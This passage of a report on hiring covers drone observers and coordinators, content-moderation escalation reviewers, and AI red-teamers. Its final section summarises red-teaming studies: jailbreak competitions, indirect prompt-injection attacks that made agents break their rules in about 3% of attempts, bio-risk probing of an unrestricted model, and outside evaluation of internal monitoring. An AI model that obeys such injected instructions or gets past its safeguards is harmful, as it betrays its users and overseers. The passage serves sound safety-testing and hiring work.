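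Sometimes they made the opposite mistake. Eight of the ten reported at least once that the drone looked level with the Cessna or above it, although the researchers had told them it was 200 feet lower. A flight instructor among them called the illusion overpowering. Knowing the drone's true position evidently doesn't dispel the illusion, but training might help observers work around it, for instance by teaching them to measure gaps against an aircraft's known wingspan.

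In Kansas, the drone was simulated, so the observers couldn't see it. The researchers calculated that in 54 of 336 usable encounters, the aircraft would have come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of a drone that stayed on course. Observers saw no need for a manoeuvre in 22 of these near-collisions (41%). In the other 32, the crew manoeuvred, and only four remained near-collisions. Most of the remaining danger was therefore due to bad judgment rather than slow flying.

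In another 139 encounters, the aircraft would have broken a wider safety margin but not come close enough to count as a near-collision. The crew manoeuvred in 71 of these (51%), compared with 59% of the near-collisions, so observers could hardly tell the two apart. This comparison is a little unfair to the observers because the aircraft was supposed to fly at 500 feet and the drone at 400, so whether an encounter counted as a near-collision probably depended on a few feet of altitude, a difference nobody on the ground could have seen.

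Under Part 107, an observer must be able to see the drone, so these results apply best to longer flights in which observers watch only the surrounding sky. Crognale also found that observers couldn't judge the risk of a collision unless they could see both aircraft at once. An employer can help by placing observers where they can see both, or by giving them a display of the drone's position.

### Choosing observers

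The Kansas experiment is weak evidence that employers should hire pilots as observers. Observers with a private pilot's licence saw the aircraft at least two miles away in about 65% of their encounters. The figure was about 30% for student pilots and licensed drone pilots, and 10% for people with no aviation experience. But only three of the 19 observers had a private licence, and two of them worked on the one clearly overcast day, when aircraft stood out well against the cloud. None of the ten observers who looked for the faster Cirrus had aviation experience. ASSURE's statistical test of experience was inconclusive, although ASSURE's summary lists experience as a factor that affected performance.

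Other professional experience doesn't guarantee that someone will be good at observing drones either. In a study by the Volpe Center (2019), a US government transport research centre, airport tower controllers noticed a small drone near the airfield only 19 out of 72 times. When they did notice it, they usually overestimated its height.

ASSURE found no link between eyesight and detection distance, but every observer had at least one eye with normal vision or better, and nobody's weaker eye was worse than 20/30. The experiment therefore couldn't show how someone with poor eyesight would do. A basic eye test is cheap and worth including, but there is no evidence for preferring a candidate with exceptional vision to one with normal vision.

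An employer would learn more from a field test than from a licence or an eye chart. ASSURE recommends that trainees show in a practical exercise that they can keep a drone separated from other aircraft, and an employer could use the same exercise to choose among applicants. Some aircraft should be on course for a near-collision and others should pass safely, so that the examiner can count both missed warnings and false alarms. The test should also include a long period with no other aircraft, to measure how well the candidate stays vigilant.

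Conditions can matter as much as the person. In Kansas, observers generally saw aircraft from further away under cloud than in bright sun. Crognale's observers did better when they knew roughly where to look. A company that briefs observers on local flight paths and doesn't make them face the sun may gain more than it would by rejecting more applicants.

### The two jobs in Part 108

The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rule would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Nobody on the crew would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the proposal's reasoning that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous and will keep shrinking.

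The proposal replaces the pilot with a flight coordinator and an operations supervisor. The supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights and for making sure that staff have the right training. The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) adds that the main legal responsibility would move from individuals to the company.

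The proposal would require every company to have an operations supervisor, according to a passage quoted in Commercial UAV News. But an FAA fact sheet lists both the supervisor and the flight coordinator under the certificate, the stricter of two kinds of approval, for which the agency would review a company's plans more thoroughly. A company seeking only the simpler permit should therefore check the final text before deciding how many coordinators it needs.

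*Part 108 Explained*, by the training company Pilot Institute, says operations supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise. Supervisors and flight coordinators would each have their own knowledge and training requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. This flexibility is reasonable because a pilot's certificate shows that someone can fly an aircraft, which a coordinator mostly won't do. But it also means that coordinators' abilities could vary widely. A former air traffic controller and a warehouse worker with a week's training might both qualify, so the employer would have to find out whether each can spot a drone drifting off course.

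These requirements could still change. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final rule since July, and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. When the FAA reopened public comments in January 2026, it asked about right of way and how aircraft broadcast their positions, not about crew jobs. This may mean it was fairly content with the jobs as proposed, but that is only a guess.

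How the right-of-way question is settled will affect what a coordinator can do. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some areas. The coordinator's display may not show such an aircraft, and then even an attentive coordinator couldn't respond to it, though an observer in the field might have heard it.

### What the security assessment shows

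Part 108 would also require supervisors and coordinators to pass a security threat assessment by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens US air passengers. The proposed assessment, at TSA's Level 3, includes checks of criminal history, immigration status and terrorist watchlists. Applicants would give identity and background information at an enrolment centre. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Securing the Skies* reports an estimated fee of $244 and about an hour and a half of the applicant's time.

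The agencies have two main reasons. TSA already vets workers with similar jobs in other kinds of transport, and it worries that criminals or terrorists could misuse delivery drones. A coordinator who can redirect an aircraft weighing several hundred pounds could do a lot of harm.

However, the assessment doesn't measure fitness for the job, including eyesight, attention, spatial ability, judgment, and a coordinator's willingness to ground a fleet on the busiest delivery day of the year. Most applicants will presumably pass, so it is also of little use for choosing among them. It doesn't replace the employer's own check for conflicts of interest.

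The practical details may not be settled. DRONELIFE (2026) reported that in September 2026 TSA asked for industry representatives to join technical discussions of the Part 108 security requirements. An employer planning a trial should leave time for the assessment, and make job offers conditional on it if the final rule keeps the requirement.

### What military selection can offer

Armed forces have much more experience of choosing drone crews. The US Air Force at first relied mainly on people already trained to fly crewed aircraft, but since about 2010 it has also trained people specifically for drones. Candidates take the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test, a written exam of verbal, mathematical and spatial skills and knowledge of aviation. They also take the computerised Test of Basic Aviation Skills. In one part they use a map and a camera view to work out which way a drone is facing,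 and in others they follow moving targets with a joystick and pedals, sometimes while listening for particular numbers.

The Air Force combines these results with flying experience into a single score for pilot candidates. Its researchers found that the score predicts who will complete drone training about as well as it predicts who will complete crewed-aircraft training. This evidence is useful because it comes from real trainees rather than student volunteers in a laboratory.

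But completing training doesn't show that someone will do the job well. If nine in ten trainees finish, completion only screens out the weakest tenth and can't show which of the rest will be excellent. Training also probably measures how well people perform at their best more than how attentive they are in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift. Some people leave training because of illness or a change of mind, which aptitude tests aren't meant to predict.

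Civilian employers shouldn't copy the whole battery, either. A military drone typically has a pilot who controls one aircraft and a second person who operates its cameras, whereas a coordinator may oversee many aircraft without steering any, so the joystick tests are probably the least relevant part. Map orientation and doing two things at once are closer to the coordinator's job, and the Air Force meta-analysis of work with automation also supports testing spatial ability and working memory.

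### One coordinator, many drones

Part 107 doesn't let one person fly or observe more than one drone at a time. Delivery companies want to change this because a service that needs one employee per drone may never pay for itself. Under the proposed Part 108, one supervisor could oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some circumstances, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*. Experts told the publication that the proposal's rules on oversight are sometimes inconsistent.

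Supporters of large fleets argue that the number of drones is a poor measure of workload, because a drone that flies itself without trouble needs almost no attention. Researchers haven't settled the question. A NASA working group on such operations listed among its topics the "effects (or lack thereof)" of the number of aircraft on workload and situational awareness.

A simple calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose each drone needs help once in ten flying hours and each problem takes two minutes to solve. A coordinator with one drone would wait an average of ten hours between problems and would probably struggle to stay alert. With 20 drones, a problem would occur about every half hour, and the chance that another drone needed help during those two minutes would be only about 6%. With 100 drones, a problem would occur every six minutes, and the chance of an overlap would be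 about 28%.

A moderate number of drones might make the job easier to do well, as long as their problems are unrelated. But a storm or a failed communications network can affect the whole fleet at once, and a coordinator who seemed comfortable with 20 drones then has 20 problems to handle. A limit on drones per coordinator that is based on average workload wouldn't account for this danger. Companies should base it on the worst failure that is likely to affect several drones together, and on how many of them can land safely without help.

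Whom to hire also depends on the number of drones. An employer flying one or two needs someone who can keep watching when nothing happens, much like a visual observer. With dozens, the coordinator needs to decide quickly which drone to help first and remember which others are waiting.

The work sample should use as many simulated drones as the coordinator will supervise on the job, and include both a quiet stretch and a failure that affects many drones at once. The examiner should score the order in which candidates deal with problems as well as their speed, because a candidate should fail for quickly rescuing a drone over an empty field while another descends towards a school. If the company doubles the number of drones per coordinator, it should retest its existing coordinators.

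## Hiring content-moderation escalation reviewers

Social media platforms and AI companies employ escalation reviewers to settle cases that software and front-line moderators can't. Companies are handing the easier cases to AI. Meta has begun testing moderation tools built on large language models and plans to use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The cases that still reach a person will tend to be harder or more serious than before, so a bad hire will probably do more damage.

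### From a flag to the police or an appeal

Suppose somebody posts in Polish about a town councillor: "We know which tram she takes on Thursdays." X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes how the platform, formerly Twitter, would handle such a post. Software looks for signs of abuse that it has learned from past violations. It either acts on the post or sends it to a person, depending on how accurate the model has been. A front-line moderator checks the post against X's rules and, if it breaks none, considers whether it might be illegal under local law. Unclear cases go for a second or third opinion, then to specialists in policy or legal requests, and finally to the company's lawyers.

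The front-line moderator has little to go on, because the post contains no insult, weapon or explicit threat. It could be menacing, or just a joke about a politician who only takes the tram when there are cameras. The escalation reviewer has to know Polish well enough to catch the tone, which a translation can easily lose. The reviewer also needs local knowledge, since the post means something different if a stranger attacked another councillor last month.

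The reviewer also has to know the company's legal duties. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, a company that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must tell the authorities. A reviewer who thinks the threat is real but only deletes the post could put the company in breach and leave the councillor unprotected.

If the reviewer removes the post, its author may appeal and say it was a joke. Someone else, preferably another Polish speaker, should then decide whether to believe this. Often nobody will find out whether the decision was right.

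| Skill | Why this case needs it | How to test a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The tone decides whether the post is a threat | Explain ambiguous posts without translation software |
| Regional knowledge | Recent local events change the meaning | Say what context is missing, then decide again once it is supplied |
| Legal knowledge | The company may have to tell the police | Short job knowledge test |
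| Consistency | An appeal shouldn't depend on who picks it up | Decide some cases twice, with the names and political parties changed |
| Judgement under uncertainty | The evidence stays incomplete | Decide cases that divided experienced reviewers, giving reasons and a level of confidence |

Consistency is easy to measure badly. Suppose that a candidate and an experienced reviewer each uphold 90% of removals. Even if both decided at random, they would agree on 82% of cases, because they would both uphold 81% and both reverse 1%. If they actually agree on 88%, this sounds impressive but is only slightly better than chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

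kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (.88 − .82) ÷ (1 − .82) = .33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An employer can make the test more informative by choosing cases where about half the decisions deserve a reversal, because a candidate who upholds every decision will then do badly. Kappa measures only agreement, so two reviewers who share a prejudice can still get a high score.

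### Front-line moderators and in-house specialists

Platforms usually hire many of their front-line moderators through outside contractors and employ more of their specialists directly. X uses both its own employees and contractors' staff to handle reports of illegal content. New moderators take classes, watch experienced colleagues and then work on live cases. Auditors check these early decisions, and the moderator must receive coaching on any mistake the day it comes up.

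After that, contractors' staff at X get individual mentoring through a quality assurance programme, while X's own employees get it from lawyers. This suggests that X mainly wants contractors' staff to apply the policy as written, and wants its own employees to work out what to do when the policy or the law is unclear. If so, the employer should hire for these abilities separately. Front-line candidates can show that they apply the policy as written by deciding a hundred short cases quickly, but specialist candidates need perhaps ten difficult cases and enough time to explain each decision.

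X says it hires people with backgrounds in law, political science, psychology, communications, sociology, cultural studies and languages. Evidence from programming and radiology makes it plausible that subject knowledge helps reviewers notice mistakes. But a degree is an indirect measure of that knowledge. A former local journalist with no law degree may know much more about Polish rules on threats than a law graduate does. There is better evidence for selecting people by a job knowledge test than by years of experience, and a test also gives the journalist a fair chance.

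Employers can promote front-line moderators instead of hiring from outside. This lets them review thousands of a candidate's past decisions, far more than any work sample provides. However, a moderator's quality score mostly measures agreement with the policy and the auditor. The moderators with the highest scores may be the least likely to say that a rule has produced an absurd result, which is part of an escalation reviewer's job. Employers should therefore also look at the decisions a candidate disputed and how often the candidate turned out to be right.

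The supply of such candidates is probably shrinking. At Meta, people will still handle appeals against account bans and contact with the police, and experts will train and evaluate the AI systems, according to Briefly's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. A company that replaces most of its front-line staff still has to fill senior jobs, but has fewer people gaining the experience those jobs require. It may need to hire trainees for escalation work and have them decide ordinary cases for several months first, even if the software could handle those cases more cheaply.

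These reviewers will also see the AI's verdict before they decide. At least some test cases should therefore include a confident but wrong recommendation from the AI, as in the experiment with radiologists.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions. Article 20 requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not only by automated means (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The article doesn't specify what qualifications these staff need.

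It also doesn't clearly require a person to read every complaint. A 2024 article on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that the word "supervision" leaves room for people to oversee the process at a higher level. On that reading, a platform could let software decide most appeals while qualified staff check samples and correct the system.

This would save a great deal of labour, but it would also change the job. A reviewer who reads individual appeals needs to judge each one well, while one who supervises software that decides 10,000 a day needs to notice patterns, such as repeated rejections of appeals from speakers of one dialect. That takes some understanding of statistics as well as of moderation, and a candidate who is excellent at single cases may not have it. The labour-saving reading of the law is also harder to defend as a safeguard, because a person whose appeal the software wrongly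 rejected may never reach a human.

KPMG compared independent audits of platforms under the DSA and found that duties related to content moderation had received the most negative opinions, with Article 20, which covers complaint handling, among the worst. This doesn't prove that the staff were unqualified, since the article also covers matters such as how promptly platforms answer.

Article 42, also in Prighter's copy of the law, places an extra duty on the largest platforms. At least every six months, they must publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language and indicators of accuracy for each language. They must also describe these people's qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support.

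X's report lists 1,275 moderators, who also work on content from outside the EU. By primary language, 1,117 work in English, 69 in German, 67 in French, 15 in Spanish and five in Portuguese, with one each in Bulgarian and Italian. Even counting second languages, the report lists nobody for 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Romanian and Swedish, and only one person for Polish.

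An employer needs at least two escalation reviewers for each language in which it makes serious decisions, and realistically more, to cover nights and holidays. If the only Polish speaker made the first decision on the post about the tram, no colleague could give a second opinion or hear the appeal without a translation. An AI system that reads Polish doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who depends on machine translation can't easily tell when the translation is wrong.

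Regulators read these figures. In 2024, the European Commission asked X for internal documents after the company's reports showed that it had almost 20% fewer moderators and covered seven EU languages, down from 11 (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*). *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared six major platforms and found that the smaller ones left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic also had far fewer moderators than English relative to the amount of content.

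Other platforms have more moderators, but their numbers are falling too. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. It removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. People took part in the other six million or so removals, roughly 1,600 per moderator. This figure understates the workload because moderators also review many posts that they leave up. Social Media Today also reported that Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in its next one.

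About a third of X's moderators had been in their current role for less than a year, and fewer than a fifth for five years or more. (The experience figures add up to 1,329 people instead of 1,275, so X may have counted some of them twice.) Having many newcomers makes consistent decisions harder, though this matters less if the escalation reviewers are experienced moderators.

None of these totals shows how many people decide escalated cases or how well they do it. X measures errors by counting how many users appeal and how many win. This misses every wrong removal that nobody contests, and a platform could appear more accurate by rejecting more appeals. Someone judging whether a platform hired well should ask for the number of escalation reviewers in each language and the results of blind second reviews.

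### Screening for resilience

Reviewers may spend their days looking at beatings, child abuse and suicides, so some employers try to find out in advance who can handle the work. When Facebook settled a lawsuit by moderators in 2020, it agreed to have its US contractors screen applicants for emotional resilience. A typical questionnaire asks people how far they agree that they recover quickly from stressful events or stay calm under pressure. An interviewer may also ask how they have coped with upsetting experiences, or show them an example of the material and see how they react.

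A hiring test for escalation reviewers could be designed to predict accurate decisions, later distress or resignation. A reviewer can make excellent decisions for a year while sleeping badly, or feel fine because they have stopped looking closely. An employer buying a test should ask which of these outcomes the seller has measured. Evidence that high scorers stay longer in the job doesn't show that they judge posts better or are healthy.

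Surveys of current moderators are weak evidence that a resilience questionnaire can predict who will become distressed. If moderators complete resilience and distress questionnaires on the same day, the scores will probably correlate, because someone who is already distressed is unlikely to report recovering quickly from stress. These surveys also miss people who left because they couldn't bear the work. A convincing study would test applicants before their first shift, hire them without looking at the scores, record what each person viewed, and follow everyone for at least a year, including those who resigned. It would also compare them with similar employees who don't view disturbing material, because some people become distressed in any job.

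Even a test that worked moderately well would not prevent most cases of serious distress among the people hired. Suppose that a quarter of applicants would become seriously distressed within a year, that test scores correlate at .20 with staying well, and that the employer hires only the better-scoring half. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as the Taylor–Russell method, about 20% of those hired would become distressed instead of 25%. Of every 100 people rejected, about 70 would not have become seriously distressed. The assumed correlation of .20 may well be too high, because applicants know what the employer wants to hear.

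A more basic objection to resilience screening is that it treats a dangerous workplace as a weakness in the applicant. The employer decides how many violent videos a person watches in a day, whether the software blurs them or mutes the sound, and when the person can switch to other work. An employer that selects people for toughness may feel less need to change these conditions. Screening can also discourage people from asking for help later, because someone who got the job by claiming to be unshakeable has a reason to hide that they are struggling.

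Some candidates are probably at higher risk of harm from this work and would be better off in another job. Employers can reduce much of this risk by describing the material honestly before making an offer and letting candidates withdraw without giving a reason. This leaves the decision to the candidates, who know their own history best. A clinical test is harder to justify, and US law allows one only after a conditional offer.

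X's report describes resilience as part of the support for people already doing the work. Moderators attend compulsory sessions on resilience, self-care and vicarious trauma (psychological harm from seeing what has happened to others), and mental health professionals offer individual and group meetings. The report doesn't show whether the sessions prevent distress, but they are at least based on the idea that anyone in the job could experience it.

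### When a chatbot user threatens violence

AI companies now face a version of the tram case in private conversations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff review it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and users can appeal against a ban.

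OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had earlier described the reviewers as a small team trained on the company's usage policies. Knowing the policies is enough to decide whether someone broke a rule, but deciding whether that person is about to hurt somebody is closer to what forensic psychologists and police threat assessors do. OpenAI's 2026 statement describes the reviewers' training and the limits on their access to user data, but not the professional background they need.

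Much can depend on the decision to escalate a case. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided not to, according to The Decoder's report on a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned the user's account. In February 2026, the user became the main suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

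In a letter to the Canadian government that month, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police.

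OpenAI's software flagged the account, reviewers read it, and enough people were worried to hold a debate, so the failure came after the account was noticed. Either the threshold was wrong or the people who applied it were, and outsiders can't yet tell which. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. British Columbia has also sued (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If the lawsuits' claim is true, hiring more perceptive reviewers would have changed nothing, because somebody else had the power to overrule them.

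The threshold is also harder to set than it looks in hindsight. Suppose software flags conversations from 100,000 users, ten of whom will attack someone. A reviewing team that correctly refers eight of the ten and wrongly refers only 1% of the others will refer about 1,000 harmless people to the police. If the team lowers its threshold to catch nine, without getting better at telling the two groups apart, it will refer about 3,000. These numbers are invented, but attackers are rare enough that any real team faces the same problem. Each false alarm may send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, and users who expect this may stop talking about violent thoughts.

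A ban doesn't remove the danger, though. O'Leary acknowledged that the suspect had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities released the suspect's name. A reviewer who bans a worrying user may also lose the chance to see what that person says next. Candidates should be able to explain what a ban would achieve in a particular case. When a company changes its criteria, it should apply the new ones to recent bans as well as to new flags.

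Threats of self-harm call for different judgement. In 2025, OpenAI said that, to protect users' privacy, it wasn't referring these cases to the police, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) also reported. OpenAI's 2026 statement describes directing users to crisis services and, in rare cases, telling a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked. A reviewer who helps decide whether to tell parents should understand how suicidal people talk and consider that a parent may be part of what the teenager fears. Experience of judging threats against other people doesn't necessarily prepare someone for this.

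For both kinds of case, an employer can build a work sample from old conversations with the identifying details removed. It should include violent fiction, angry exaggeration and a few real threats that never name a target. Experienced threat assessors should agree on the answers before anyone knows what the user went on to do, or hindsight will influence the scoring. The interview could present a case in which the candidate wants to call the police and a senior manager says no. A good answer would include recording the disagreement and taking it to someone with the authority to decide, and the candidate is entitled to ask who that is.

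Outsiders have little information to judge these teams by. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments, but not the number of users OpenAI referred to the police over threats of violence. Publishing that number, and how many of the referrals the police considered justified, would help show whether the threshold for referral is sensible and would give the reviewers some of the feedback they rarely get.

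## Hiring model red-teamers

AI developers find red-teamers in five main ways. They employ a permanent team, invite experts in fields such as virology, pay crowdworkers by the task, run competitions that almost anyone can enter, or let staff from an outside organisation work inside the company as embedded assessors.

| Route | How people get in | Usual vetting | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
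| In-house team | Ordinary job application | Full employment checks | Unreleased models and the engineers who build them | Low, because the developer employs them |
| Invited experts | Application or invitation | Credentials, conflicts of interest, confidentiality agreement | Selected unreleased models for a limited time | Limited, because the developer often pays them and approves what they publish |
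| Crowdworkers | Sign-up on a job platform | Little beyond location, age and past ratings | A chat window | No career at stake, but no say in what happens to their findings |
| Open competition | Online registration | Little, except for dangerous topics | Released models or a special test system | Fairly high, though the organiser sets the targets and rules |
| Embedded assessors | Agreement between their employer and the developer | Checks by both organisations | Internal models and records, sometimes staff | Depends on the contract |

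### Employees and invited experts

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, which has existed since 2018. It reports that simple techniques often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that many faults lie in the software around the model. A company that recruits only machine-learning researchers would therefore exclude good candidates, such as someone who has spent ten years testing the security of ordinary websites.

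An in-house team can see almost everything, but its members have the most to lose by delaying a launch. Outside experts have less to lose and bring knowledge that no single team has.

OpenAI published its criteria for outside red-teamers in 2023, when it set up a network of them. It wanted demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for people from different backgrounds and countries who spoke more than one language. Technical ability was welcome but not essential. Members signed confidentiality agreements, and some might work only five to ten hours a year. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke a total of 45 languages.

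A recruiter can easily check expertise and language skills, but passion for AI safety, like the safety mindset that AVSC wants in drivers, is easy to claim and hard to measure. The list also leaves out persistence, which was associated with finding more of the rare targets in Peltier and Becker's search experiment.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from probing by subject experts, who judge how capable a model is. For example, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a version of its model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert.

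Getting past a model's safeguards and judging the answers it gives need different people. A skilled red-teamer may get a chatbot to answer a question about viruses without knowing whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense, while a virologist who has never tried to get past safeguards can tell whether it would work in a laboratory. Pairing the two is probably better than searching for someone who excels at both.

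The contracts limit what outside experts can tell the public. According to excerpts OpenAI published, testers need its written approval before publishing their results, and the terms of the agreement are confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors who hope for another contract still have a reason to soften their criticism.

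### Biology, chemistry and cyber

Biological, chemical and cyber work calls for extra vetting because a successful test can itself be dangerous. It can leave the red-teamer with accurate instructions for making a pathogen, and anyone able to recognise that they are accurate also knows more than most people about how to misuse them.

Developers partly solve this by restricting who can take part. When OpenAI ran a bounty programme on biological risks in 2025, it admitted only people it had invited or approved, and looked for experience in red-teaming, security or the relevant science. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

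Finding red-teamers for nuclear weapons risks is harder, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is classified. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The agency's specialists already had clearance, so Anthropic didn't need to find and vet its own. But a developer that relies on government specialists may have to accept their verdict without seeing all their reasoning.

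The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has listed several levels of vetting in its job advertisements. Successful candidates needed a criminal record check and basic government vetting. The institute strongly preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, and some jobs needed higher clearance. British guidance normally expects at least three years' residence in the country for a counter-terrorist check and five for the next level up. The institute has encouraged people who don't meet the usual nationality rules to apply, so it seems to recognise that clearance keeps out some good candidates.

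Recruiting only from a narrow pool of cleared experts can make a fault more likely to be missed. Suppose ten experts each have a 10% chance of finding a certain fault. If they work independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one finds it. A hundred members of the public, each with only a 3% chance, would find it 95% of the time. But if recognising the fault takes specialist knowledge, and each member of the public has a 0.1% chance, the group's chance falls to about 10%. Real testers tend to share ideas, so all these figures are too high.

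A developer can therefore have a large, lightly vetted group test whether the safeguards hold on questions whose answers would do little harm, and have a few cleared experts examine the dangerous details. The experts shouldn't be the only people who test the safeguards, because a small group with similar careers is likely to try similar attacks.

### Who finds the faults

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) ran an early large study at Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get language models to behave badly. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, or around 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

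Figures like these show who made the most attempts, not whose attempts were best. Readers often take them as proof that a few talented people do most of the useful red-teaming, but a person who repeats one idea 600 times may contribute less than someone who finds three unrelated faults in an afternoon.

Anthropic's public test of a new set of safeguards in February 2025 gives a better idea of skill, because everyone faced the same eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, and four of them, about 1%, got through all eight levels. This suggests that an employer who hires five people without a work sample could easily end up with nobody who can beat a well-defended system, although the share of people with the ability may be higher than 1%, since some participants may have given up early.

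In an earlier test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype of the same safeguards. None found a single method that worked on every test question. The later participants were not necessarily better, because the prototype was stricter and refused many more harmless requests.

Two larger competitions show how much a red-teamer's success depends on the target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, meaning models that can use tools and take actions. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, also about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant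 model to 8.5% against the least resistant.

Someone who attacked only the weakest model could therefore have 17 times as many successes as an equally skilled person who attacked only the strongest. A candidate's competition record means little unless the recruiter knows which models the candidate attacked and how many attempts they made. The 464 people in the second competition averaged about 19 successes each, but a few experts could have produced most of the successes.

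A work sample avoids most of these problems, because every candidate tests the same practice model. The employer should count how many different faults each candidate finds rather than how many attempts succeed, and mark down reports that call harmless behaviour a fault. It should also score how easily an engineer could reproduce each fault from the written report.

### Does a varied team find more?

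Developers often say they want diverse red-teamers. Diversity could help because people's backgrounds may affect which faults they look for and whether they recognise a fault when they see it.

The evidence for the second effect is better. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had people try to get a model to produce harmful content about particular demographic groups. Other people, some of them members of the group being described, then judged the conversations. Members were more likely than outsiders to judge that the model had broken a rule. Neither set of judges is automatically right, but a company that asks only outsiders will probably underestimate how often its model offends the people it describes.

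Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tested the first effect less directly. In late 2024 it brought together participants from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in language models, in English and in their own languages. They found many stereotypes that tests designed in the West would be unlikely to cover, and more of their findings came from regional languages than from English. But the participants were testing for biases they already knew about, and no team of outsiders attempted the same task for comparison. The exercise therefore shows that local knowledge is useful, but not how much a team without it would miss.

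Microsoft's team also says that automated tests can't supply cultural competence, and recommends designing tests for a language's own political and social setting instead of translating English ones. That is a sensible reason to hire a Thai speaker before releasing a model in Thailand, but it isn't evidence that a demographically varied team will find more cyber vulnerabilities.

Good comparisons of professional backgrounds are scarce. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experts caught more of a coding agent's defects, so a chemist will plausibly notice chemical errors that a lawyer would miss. Whether a team of a chemist, a lawyer and a novelist is better than three chemists must depend on what the model is for.

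An employer can measure how much a candidate would add to an existing team. Suppose a practice model has 20 planted faults, and Ana finds 12, Ben 11 and Chloe 7. If Ana and Ben have 10 faults in common, they find 13 between them, whereas Ana and Chloe find 17 if they have only 2 in common. Ana and Chloe would then be the better pair to hire, even though Ben scored higher than Chloe, and the employer could not have learned this from a demographic questionnaire.

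### Assessors who work inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures. For example, nobody can check through a chat window whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

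Developers began to give outside evaluators more access during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

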